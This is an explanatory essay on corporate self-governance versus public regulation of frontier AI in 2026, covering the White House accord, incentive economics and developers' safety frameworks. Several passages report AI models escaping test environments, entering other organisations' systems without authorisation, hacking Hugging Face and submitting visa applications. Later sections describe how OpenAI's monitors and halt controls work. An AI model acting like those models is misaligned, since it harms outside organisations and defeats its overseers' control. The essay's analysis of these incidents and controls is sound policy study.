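# Corporate governance as a substitute for public regulation of safety-critical technologies

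## What a regulator does and what companies are now asked to do instead

A safety-critical technology is one whose failure can kill people or cause other severe harm, such as an airliner, a nuclear reactor or a chemical plant. Governments have mostly dealt with these technologies through public regulation, in which a government body makes binding rules and enforces them, with the power to inspect companies, stop their operations and punish violations. But the operating company's engineers build the safeguards, its staff test them, and its directors decide how much to spend on both. Private governance means the safety rules, checks and decisions that come from companies, or from bodies that companies set up or pay. Self-regulation is private governance in which a company or industry sets and enforces its own rules. A chemical firm that hires an outside inspector practises private governance.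 If it also writes the inspection standard and decides alone what to do about the results, it is regulating itself.

The United States has had dedicated federal regulators for aviation and nuclear power for decades, but it has none for advanced AI. As of late 2026, it relies largely on companies' voluntary commitments, although some state and European laws impose limited requirements.

People who defend private governance may mean that it can substitute for public regulation, and so works where no regulator exists, or that it complements regulation, and works only alongside a regulator. Evidence that it works as a complement is weak support for using it as a substitute. US airlines, for example, run programmes in which pilots and mechanics report their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the national aviation regulator, takes part in these programmes and can still act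 against an airline that ignores the problems reported. Even if the programmes work well, they are poor evidence of how airlines would behave if the FAA did not exist.

### The seven jobs of a regulator

Whether anything can replace a regulator depends on what a regulator does. The work divides into seven jobs, illustrated here with examples from the FAA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US reactors.

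1. Setting acceptable risk. No aircraft is perfectly safe, so somebody has to decide how safe is safe enough. FAA guidance for airliners tolerates a catastrophic failure only if it is "extremely improbable", which the agency puts at about one in a billion per flight hour.
2. Getting information. A nuclear plant that declares an emergency must notify the NRC within an hour, whether or not anyone outside the fence would have noticed.
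3. Verifying it. Since the late 1970s the NRC has kept resident inspectors at reactor sites. Its rules forbid plant staff to warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived.
4. Stopping unsafe activity. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.
5. Punishing and compensating. In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million against the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where acid had corroded a deep cavity into the reactor's steel lid. For victims of an accident, a federal law that dates from 1957 obliges reactor owners to carry insurance and to share the cost of claims above it.
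6. Spreading lessons. When the FAA finds an unsafe condition in one aircraft that probably exists in others of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, and every operator of that design must comply.
7. Answering to the public. Anyone whose interests a reactor licence may affect can ask the NRC for a hearing, and the Senate confirms the commissioners who run the agency.

A regulator's jobs depend on one another. Unverified information is only the company's word, and an inspector's findings change little if nobody can act on them. Companies are also better suited to some of these jobs than to others. A firm already holds most of the information about its own plant and can often check it more cheaply than an agency could, but fining itself or paying strangers more than a court would order is against its interests. A private arrangement might therefore do two or three of these jobs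 well and leave the rest undone, a difference that is lost when "self-regulation" is judged as a whole.

### Why advanced AI is hard to regulate from outside

Engineers can compare a failed aircraft part with its drawing, but no equivalent exists for a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time. Developers train the model on vast amounts of data, test it to find out what it can do, and can explain only a small part of how it works. In 2026 this led to a series of embarrassing incidents during testing, the stage at which developers look for dangerous behaviour. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, recounts that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and then entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents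 in which their models reached beyond the test environment.

The technology also changes within months, while legislatures and agencies take years to act. A US House of Representatives task force published a long report on AI policy in December 2024. By September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson was telling reporters that events had "rendered obsolete" its principles and proposals, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Johnson also blamed an "elusive" consensus, so speed was only part of the problem.

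The companies also know more about their models than outsiders do. They hold the models, the test results and the incident logs, and their staff use new models before the public sees them. President Trump has used the difficulty of outside inspection to argue for leaving the companies to govern themselves. Duball reports that he told journalists it is "very hard" for somebody to come and get into these models because they are so complex. The same article also describes a reason to worry about leaving oversight to the companies. The New York Times had just reported, from company emails it obtained, that staff concerns about cybersecurity at OpenAI went unheeded months before one of its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outsiders learned of those concerns through the newspaper's reporting.

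These difficulties support self-regulation less than they first seem to. Poor scientific understanding hampers a company's own safety staff as well as a government inspector, and a rapid release schedule leaves both short of time. The company's only advantage is that it knows more about its technology, and regulators elsewhere have dealt with that problem through reporting duties and resident inspectors rather than by withdrawing. The difficulties do show that a regulator of AI would depend heavily on what companies do and disclose, which is a reason to think private governance is necessary, though it may not be enough.

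### Voluntary testing and the Joint Commitment

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments before. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, promised the Biden White House that they would, among other things, conduct internal and external security testing of their AI systems before release. Those commitments carried no penalties either, and they did not call for a board committee to oversee the work.

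In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", under which developers can voluntarily give government testers access to a model before releasing it. This partly does the regulator's jobs of getting and verifying information, since officials can run their own tests instead of relying on a company's summary. But voluntary access is weaker than a legal right to inspect, because a company that expected bad results could decline.

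More ambitious plans were circulating that week. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a blueprint that a frontier developer published the day after the order. It would write recent and pending state AI laws into federal law, then bar the states from legislating separately, and it would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, as the government's main evaluator of frontier models. Two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, also had a bipartisan draft bill. But by the end of September, Congress was at an impasse and Trump still opposed federal legislation. Duball describes what came next as a stopgap.

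Trump and the leaders of six companies then signed a two-page document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, at the White House on 29 September 2026. It is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a name that can mislead. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. (xAI is now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, so later statements list SpaceX instead.) Microsoft and Amazon, which both joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

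The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces much of the wording of the signed commitments. The signatories start from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and commit companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of controls and audits.

The innermost layer is internal controls. Each company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, the degree to which a model pursues what its developers intend. This monitoring continues throughout training and deployment and covers areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", wording that came soon after the summer's incidents. In the next layer, an internal team checks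 that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that someone fixes any problems. An external auditor, meaning an outside firm or evaluator, then independently assesses whether the controls work, although the accord leaves open who counts as independent. Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company deals with the problems they identify.

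These arrangements have precedents. Large companies, especially banks, have long used the three lines model, in which the people who run an activity manage its risks, a separate function oversees those risks, and an independent internal audit checks the work of both. It is unclear whether the accord's internal team belongs to the overseeing function or to internal audit. The distinction matters because people who help design a control are poor judges of whether it works. The precedent for the board committee is the duty of oversight that directors of US companies already owe, mainly under Delaware law. This duty requires them to set up and monitor a system for detecting serious risks.

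The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The accord allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in legislation over time (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

### No penalties, some deadlines

A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty under it, and Duball notes that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the document "morally binding", and *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he predicted the companies would be "policing each other". He did name the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could go after bad actors, but pursuing offenders is different from inspecting a laboratory before anything has gone wrong.

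A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the accord. It is chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has no statutory authority. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) adds that the members commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers and that, according to the White House, they discussed no new laws or rules. One of the vice chairs, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The task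 force's leaders had already warned companies that late notification "will not be tolerated". Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force has no legal power to enforce such a warning itself, but its members' agencies have legal powers of their own.

The September text contained no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six companies, and the White House then published a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out:

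| Deadline | Commitment | Layer of the accord |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | External auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Internal controls |
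| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the independent committee of directors, which is to check whether the company is keeping its promises | Board committee |

These dates are for setting things up. A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, because nothing fixes when the auditor must finish. Oddly, that deadline also falls a month before the companies have to settle the minimum standards for the controls being audited. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that the White House spoke of commitments the companies "will aim" to meet, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls are meant to monitor. Still, the timetable improves on the September text, because anyone can check on 1 January whether each of the six named companies has announced a roadmap.

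### What the accord covers, and two views of it

The accord covers verification more fully than any other regulatory job, assigning it to an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee. The regular meetings could spread lessons between companies. Information flows upwards inside each company, and some may reach the government if Michael's reporting system is created.

The four layers cover a regulator's other jobs less well. They give nobody outside the company the power to halt a training run or block a release, and they set no condition under which the company must do so itself. Punishment and compensation stay with the courts, where OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident. The auditors report to the board, and there is no provision for the public to see their findings.

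The most awkward gap is that the accord leaves each company to decide how much risk is acceptable. The internal team and the auditor ask whether controls work "as intended", and the company decides what is intended. In practice, a developer sets its limits in a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when they appear. The framework may contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. A developer may also write a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. These tools are useful, but a company could set its thresholds very high and still pass every audit under the accord by operating its controls flawlessly.

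Commentators disagree about how much such gaps matter. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the document as a path towards a self-regulation standard for frontier AI. He calls it "in many ways a positive step", but grants that other questions about governing these systems remain unanswered. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, is less hopeful about self-regulation. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, published by the Brookings Institution shortly before the signing, Wheeler (2026) argues that self-regulation alone will not ensure that AI companies make their decisions in the public interest.

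Londono and Wheeler could agree on nearly every fact about the accord and still judge it differently. Londono starts from what the companies have newly promised to do, and on that measure four layers of checking are better than none. Wheeler is concerned with whose interests govern the decisions, which better checking does not settle. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center criticised the accord over what economists call an externality, harm that falls on people other than the company that causes it. In remarks that Duball quotes, Pascal said that a race between developers drives unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people", and called for legal liability and regulation. If he is right about the race, a company with excellent controls may still have good commercial reasons to accept more risk than the public would.

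## When a company has reason to make its technology safe

Whether a race between developers makes them unsafe, as Pascal claims, depends on what a company gains and loses by being careful. A small model keeps track of both. Suppose a company can spend an amount C each year on extra testing and security. The spending lowers the yearly chance of a disaster by d. The disaster would do total harm H, and the company would bear part of it, B, through compensation, lost customers and a fallen share price. The remainder, H − B, is the externality. A company that looks only at its average financial result spends the money if

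d × B > C

while society as a whole gains from the spending if

d × H > C.

In an invented example, a company can spend $1 billion a year on safety to cut the yearly chance of a disaster by 0.8 percentage points, from 1.5 per cent to 0.7 per cent. The disaster would do $500 billion of harm, so the spending avoids an average of 0.008 × $500 billion = $4 billion of harm a year, four times what it costs. But if the company can lose at most $100 billion, it avoids an average of only $0.8 billion a year in losses to itself, so it does not spend the money. It would do so only if it bore more than $125 billion of the harm, or a quarter.

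A company can therefore behave well without bearing the whole harm. If the same protection cost $0.5 billion, this company would buy it without prompting. A self-interested company buys the cheap precautions but omits some expensive ones that are still worth having, so a large safety budget does not prove that it is doing enough.

### What the company can lose

The cap of $100 billion matters because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it could not pay in full for the harm it causes. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that somebody with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and then spend too little on running it safely.

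The legal rule changes the result. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, and in Shavell's model a firm with very few assets takes no care at all. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less than due care, so taking due care removes all its liability. Suppose the $100 billion in the example consists wholly of damages. Due care would then save the company 1.5 per cent of $100 billion, or $1.5 billion a year, so it would spend the $1 billion. This works only if a court can determine what due care was, which is hard when the technology's builders are still working it out.

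Insurance could restore some of the missing incentive by turning a remote loss into a yearly premium, but a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on somebody else. Insurance can also weaken the incentive to be careful if the insurer cannot see how careful its customer is. In Shavell's example, an insurer can easily verify a safety device but may be unable to tell how well a utility trains its operators.

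In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI, examined whether AI developers could pay a sudden bill of $20 billion. Trout found that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet easily could, but many startups could not. (The leading startups have grown enormously since then.) Trout concludes that inability to pay is not the industry's main problem. However, the article uses $20 billion because that is about the most commercial insurers will cover, and a catastrophe could cost more. The company in the example does not spend money on safety even though it could pay five times that amount.

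Bankruptcy can deprive a firm's owners of its future profits as well as its present assets. Trout discusses a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which this prospect makes firms very careful if an accident is the most likely cause of bankruptcy. If poor business results are the more likely cause, it makes firms less careful, because spending on safety makes bankruptcy more likely. Trout suspects that many AI startups fear falling behind their competitors more than they fear a rare accident. A company also has less to lose from a disaster if it expects the government to rescue it, and more to lose if it expects a crackdown.

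B also shrinks if nobody can trace the harm to the company. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists the chance of escaping a lawsuit among four factors in choosing between liability and regulation. (The others are ability to pay, administrative cost, and whether the company or the authority knows more about the risk.) The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that AI companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. If there were only an even chance that anyone would trace the disaster to the company in the example, its expected loss would halve to $50 billion, and the spending would save it just $0.4 billion a year.

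### Customers who cannot see safety

A company might still recover its safety spending by charging more for a safer product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to its AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that run chatbots. If a chatbot gives customers bad legal advice, the agency pays for the mistake, not the developer. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each agency over a fee. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

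A safer model saves the agencies money, so they will pay more for it, and the developer profits from safety even though the accidents cost it nothing directly. But the agencies keep part of the saving, so the developer may spend less on safety than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. The agencies tend to spend more than would maximise the industry's joint profit, because each gains an edge by having lower accident costs than its rivals. In this economic model, a legal minimum raises safety, though a strict one cuts profits and might drive the developer out of the market.

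Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and the result would be hard to extend to them. An agency learns what bad advice costs because bad advice is common and the losses show up in its own accounts, whereas a disaster that has never happened leaves no such record. Trout's review of the economics of product safety finds that the less customers can tell about a product's safety, the further a company's care tends to fall below the efficient level. For AI, Trout thinks ordinary users can judge everyday reliability fairly well from published tests and reviews, but a business that builds a model into its operations may struggle to foresee the consequences. Insurers and certifiers could help by vouching for products they have examined.

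Better information can only do so much, however, because customers pay to avoid harm to themselves. Airline passengers have a strong reason to prefer a safe airline because they would be on board in a crash, but most people downwind of a chemical plant have never bought anything from it. If most of the $500 billion falls on people who aren't customers, even perfectly informed customers would pay for only a small part of the protection.

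### Rivals who gain from delay

Extra testing also takes time, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers who delay a release risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. Suppose the testing in the example delays a release and the company loses $2 billion of business to rivals. It now weighs its $0.8 billion benefit against a cost of $3 billion, so testing would be worth the money only if the company bore more than $375 billion of the harm, three-quarters of the total. The cost to society rises much less, because rivals gain most of what the company loses. If all developers delayed together, the company would keep most of that $2 billion. A company can therefore sincerely support a rule for all developers but be unwilling to follow it alone.

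Competition encourages some safety work. Trout points out that a firm that stopped its models from presenting invented claims as fact would win a great many customers, so developers have good reason to work on that problem. They have less commercial reason to work on preventing rare catastrophes, because success brings no reliable advantage over competitors. The research may also be easy to copy, so the company that pays for a discovery would share the benefit with its rivals.

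Trout cites three pieces of evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks: press reports of rushed or late tests for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning researchers wanted society to give safety research more priority. This evidence is suggestive, but it does not measure how far spending falls short. Researchers could want more safety work for many reasons, and a company can close one team while funding the same work in another.

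### Managers who misjudge the risk

In practice, the company's managers don't know the true value of d and have to guess. Suppose they believe the spending would cut the yearly chance of disaster by only 0.2 percentage points. The expected yearly reduction in harm would then be 0.002 × $500 billion, or $1 billion, and even a company that expected to bear all of the harm would only break even.

Companies are likely to underestimate the danger of their technology. Trout reviews research finding that people, including managers, often treat very small probabilities as zero and believe they are safer than average. Startup founders are particularly optimistic, partly because venture capital rewards long shots. Competition can also select for optimism, because the developer willing to build the most powerful system fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. These mistakes can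 persist in an industry that has never had a catastrophe, because it lacks the frequent accidents that would soon correct them.

Developers can release an unsafe system even if they all want the best for humanity. If several developers judge independently whether the system is safe, one mistaken judgement is enough, and the chance of such a mistake rises with the number of developers. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

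A regulator also has to guess at the risks, and *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) finds that regulation falls short for that reason. But a regulator, unlike a company, does not gain market share by being the most optimistic about those risks.

### Restraint under the threat of a law

The company in the example might spend its $1 billion if it feared that a law would be worse for it. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett develop this argument in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), an economic study of voluntary pollution control. In their model, companies first choose how far to restrain themselves. Citizens then decide whether to spend time and money organising to press for a law. If they do, both sides lobby over how strict the law will be. Companies can prevent the campaign by voluntarily doing enough that the extra safety from a law would not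 be worth the time and money needed to get it.

Suppose, in the invented example, that a law would require a stricter programme that costs the company $2.5 billion a year and avoids $6 billion of expected harm. Winning the law would cost campaigners the equivalent of $3 billion a year. As before, the company bears a fifth of any harm and other people bear the rest. The table shows each side's yearly gain or loss compared with no spending and no law, excluding the company's lobbying costs.

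| Outcome | Company | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary spending | −$0.2 billion | +$3.2 billion | +$3.0 billion |
| Campaign followed by a law | −$1.3 billion | +$1.8 billion | +$0.5 billion |

Both sides do better with voluntary spending than with a campaign and a law. But the law would prevent more harm, and if it cost nothing to obtain, the total gain would be $3.5 billion, more than with voluntary spending. Self-regulation leaves society better off here only because it avoids the cost of a political fight.

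If the company is unsure whether a law will come, it must weigh a certain cost of $0.2 billion for volunteering against a possible loss of $1.3 billion for refusing. It volunteers only if it puts the chance of the law above about 15 per cent. Its decision also depends on how much it would cost campaigners to organise. If organising cost them more than $4.8 billion, they would never start, and the company could safely do nothing. If it cost only $1 billion, they would make a net gain of $3.8 billion from the law, and the company would have to offer more than its present programme to stop them from campaigning.

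Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also found some evidence for this in data from US states. Toxic emissions fell faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, and they used this membership as a measure of the threat of regulation. But companies in those states may also have been responding to their neighbours or customers.

The argument covers only people who can organise. Foreigners and future generations may suffer from a disaster, but they cannot threaten a company with legislation in Congress. The argument also depends on citizens being able to see what the company is doing and to resume their campaign if the company stops its safety programme. Otherwise, the company can avoid regulation at little cost by cutting the programme once the campaign ends. Trout cites scholars who argue that self-regulation in the US nuclear industry has lasted partly because the threat of stricter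 rules has never gone away.

In late 2026, US AI developers cannot easily judge how likely federal regulation is. Trump opposes federal legislation, but CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reported growing calls for tighter guardrails. A developer that expects those calls to fail has little reason to go beyond the accord's voluntary controls, but one that expects a different Congress may want a good safety record to show it.

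### Who joins a voluntary scheme, and who stays out

The public often cannot tell one company in an industry from another, so one company's accident damages them all. After the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, other chemical companies' shares fell too. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) treats an industry's reputation as a common resource, like a fishery. A shared reputation gives companies a reason to set up joint safety schemes, but it also creates three problems for any such scheme.

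The simplest problem with a voluntary industry scheme is free riding. A company that stays out shares in the industry's better reputation without paying for it. A scheme can survive some free riding, because the large firms with the most to lose may stay in anyway. In Lenox's account, they will stay as long as membership costs them less than the regulation or public anger they would otherwise face.

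Adverse selection means that a safety scheme attracts the wrong members. Membership reassures customers and, after an accident, helps a company argue in court that it followed accepted practice. These benefits are worth most to companies with poor safety practices. If the scheme admits anyone who applies, those companies will hurry to join, as Lenox and a co-author found in the US chemical industry. Safer companies may then stay out, since membership no longer sets them apart.

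Moral hazard begins after a company joins. Membership protects it from some of the consequences of carelessness, so it has less reason to be careful. If many members become less careful, accepted practice gets worse, which lowers the standard each member has to meet.

Lenox's remedy for adverse selection and moral hazard is to inspect members and expel those that fall short. But expulsion does not make a company safer. The company continues to operate as a free rider, and it can still cause an accident that ruins everyone's reputation. Members can do little else to it, because competition law restricts collective boycotts and similar punishments. A government could permit some of these, but this would risk helping established firms shut out cheaper rivals. It could also reward members that perform well, or publish reliable figures on every company, as the US Toxics Release Inventory does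 for factory emissions. The public could then blame the company responsible, and careful firms would no longer suffer for the failures of others.

### Four conditions to check

These arguments imply four conditions under which a company has reason to make its technology safe. Each can be checked against an industry's record. The conditions concern only motive, so a company may meet all four and still misjudge the risk.

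1. Harm returns to the company. Somebody can estimate the worst plausible accident and ask how much of it the company would pay for, counting its assets, insurance and future profits. The share it needs to bear depends on the price of safety: in the example it was a quarter, then three-quarters once delay cost the company business.
2. Performance can be observed. Customers, insurers or neighbours should be able to distinguish a careful company from a careless one before an accident. If independent experts given the same data rank the companies in quite different orders, this condition fails.
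3. Breaches cost something. The evidence to look for is a case in which a company lost money, contracts or membership because it broke a commitment. A scheme that has run for many years without one has either faultless members or no working sanction.
4. Outside intervention is a live threat. A bill with enough votes to pass would count, as would an agency with powers it has not yet used. One test is whether companies cut back their voluntary efforts after a bill fails. This condition also limits how far private governance can be a substitute for public regulation, because a company that restrains itself for fear of a law still depends on a government able to pass and enforce one.

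## Engineering controls and the decision to release or stop

Even a company with every reason to be careful has to find out how dangerous its model is and then decide what to do about it. Frontier developers describe how they plan to do this in their safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve. This section follows OpenAI's Astra through the process because in September 2026 it became the first model that OpenAI judged to have reached its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. It draws on Google's and Anthropic's frameworks for the steps that OpenAI has described less fully.

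### From a list of hazards to a test result

A developer begins by listing what could go wrong. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff study their models' capabilities and outside research, then pick the areas where severe harm seems most likely. The current areas are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; and a combined area covering automated AI research and misalignment. If nobody thinks of a hazard at this stage, the company won't set a threshold or run a test for it.

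The company sets a capability threshold for each hazard by working backwards from the harm to the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cyberattacks if, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

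Thresholds are hard to define, and the company that defines them can also change them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly caused progress to double in speed. In July 2026 Anthropic added that the second test is not met when AI tools only keep overall progress level by offsetting a slowdown elsewhere. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". To its credit, Anthropic published the change and its reasons. The definition matters because crossing this threshold is one of the conditions for a compulsory outside review of the company's risk report.

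Google's staff then test the model with tools and extra computing power, so that the result reflects what a determined user could get out of it. They also set an "alert threshold" below the critical level, which should leave time to prepare. When a model reaches the alert threshold, they assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response. They may respond by moving the alert threshold if they judge that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from dangerous. This is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but the company makes that judgement itself.

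OpenAI's staff concluded on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and further tests confirmed on 1 September that it did. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the extra monitoring and isolation that the company imposed in August based on preliminary evidence. The threshold worked as intended here, since it changed how the company handled the model during development.

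### From safeguards to a release

Google divides its safeguards into security measures and deployment measures. Security measures stop outsiders from stealing or altering the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with enough computers could use to run the model. Deployment measures limit what users can do with the model, for example by training it to refuse dangerous requests, watching for misuse and closing accounts. Both kinds can fail after release even if they passed every test, because attackers learn new methods. Anthropic expects to keep its protections against weapons misuse effective, but says it cannot guarantee this against "continually adaptive attackers".

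The developer may then set out in a safety case why the model is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the argument that it meets them, the evidence for that argument, and the scope within which the other three hold. The developer bears the burden of proof, so a reviewer should treat the system as unsafe until persuaded otherwise. For a current model, the simplest argument is inability, meaning that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if someone tried to use it for one. Astra's test results ruled out that argument for cyberattacks, so OpenAI had to argue from its safeguards and the model's behaviour, both of which are harder to establish.

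Safety cases became common in other industries after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics complained that companies were following design rules without thinking hard about whether their systems were safe. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge little empirical evidence either way, and say some critics think they create false confidence because a good safety case is difficult to write and review. Google requires one whenever a model reaches a critical level. OpenAI is more tentative. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", and the company doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

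Somebody then has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google's framework assigns this to "the appropriate governance function", a term that its one-paragraph section on governance does not explain. At Anthropic, the chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's revenue, and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months rather than for each release, although a significantly more capable model requires a separate analysis at release.

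### Monitoring and incidents

OpenAI describes its monitoring in unusual detail. While a model is working, detectors inspect its internal activity at every token, the fragment of text it produces at each step. Anything suspicious goes to a series of more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

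In November OpenAI described faster controls. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, states that training takes place without an internet connection, that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction. The automatic stop is valuable because human decisions were the slow part of the August arrangement, and a model working at machine speed could do a great deal in an hour.

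OpenAI estimates that monitoring on this scale adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used by the work it monitors, so a company under competitive pressure would be tempted to cut back on monitoring.

The last step in the process is handling incidents. After one of its models hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each workload before letting it resume. It also admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training and internal use involving tools, because it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. In effect, its staff had made a mistake in the list of hazards, the first step of the process, and discovered it while handling the incident.

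### Failure rates, and what AI developers have instead

Engineers in older industries can often quantify this process. An aircraft maker cannot show by test flights alone that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a billion flight hours. If no failure occurs in n independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95 per cent confidence), so the maker would need about three billion flight hours without one. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take more than 300 years to fly that many hours.

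Engineers therefore calculate the rate from parts whose records they know. Suppose that a hydraulic pump fails once in 100,000 hours and that an aircraft has two, either of which is sufficient. The chance that both fail in the same hour is

1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion.

Backup pumps provide the expected protection only if they fail independently. In 1989, debris from a broken engine disabled all three hydraulic systems of a United Airlines DC-10, and more than a hundred people died. Aircraft engineers now look specifically for single events that could disable several safeguards at once.

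AI developers also stack safeguards, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* calls this by the engineering term "defense in depth". But developers don't know the safeguards' failure rates. If a model's refusal training, a filter and a monitor each missed one misuse attempt in a hundred, and the misses were independent, all three would fail together once in a million attempts. If one attempt in a thousand exploited a weakness that all three shared, they would fail together about once in a thousand attempts. Nobody has a long enough record to say which figure is closer. Any such record would also go out of date quickly, because each new model behaves differently from the last. Misuse also differs from mechanical wear in a pump because people who misuse AI models deliberately look for weaknesses.

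Test results alone cannot show that a model is safe enough to release. A developer that runs 10,000 tests without a failure can conclude that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, provided the tests resemble real use. That would still allow up to 30,000 failures in 100 million similar requests. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative safety objective that a model's yearly chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people must stay below one in ten million. Demonstrating this from experience alone would take about 30 million years without such an event. The developer therefore has to rely on an argument about what the model can do, and on experts' confidence in that argument.

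The contrast with aviation is less stark for software, because aircraft certifiers generally do not accept a failure rate for a program either. They assess how rigorously its makers wrote and tested it, and they are strictest about software whose failure would be worst. But those makers start from a list of requirements and can trace each one to particular lines of code and the tests that cover them. Developers of frontier models cannot do this, because a model's abilities emerge from training and sometimes surprise the people who trained it. They can find some dangerous abilities and some faulty safeguards, which is valuable but does not give them an upper limit on the risk. Google concedes in its framework that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

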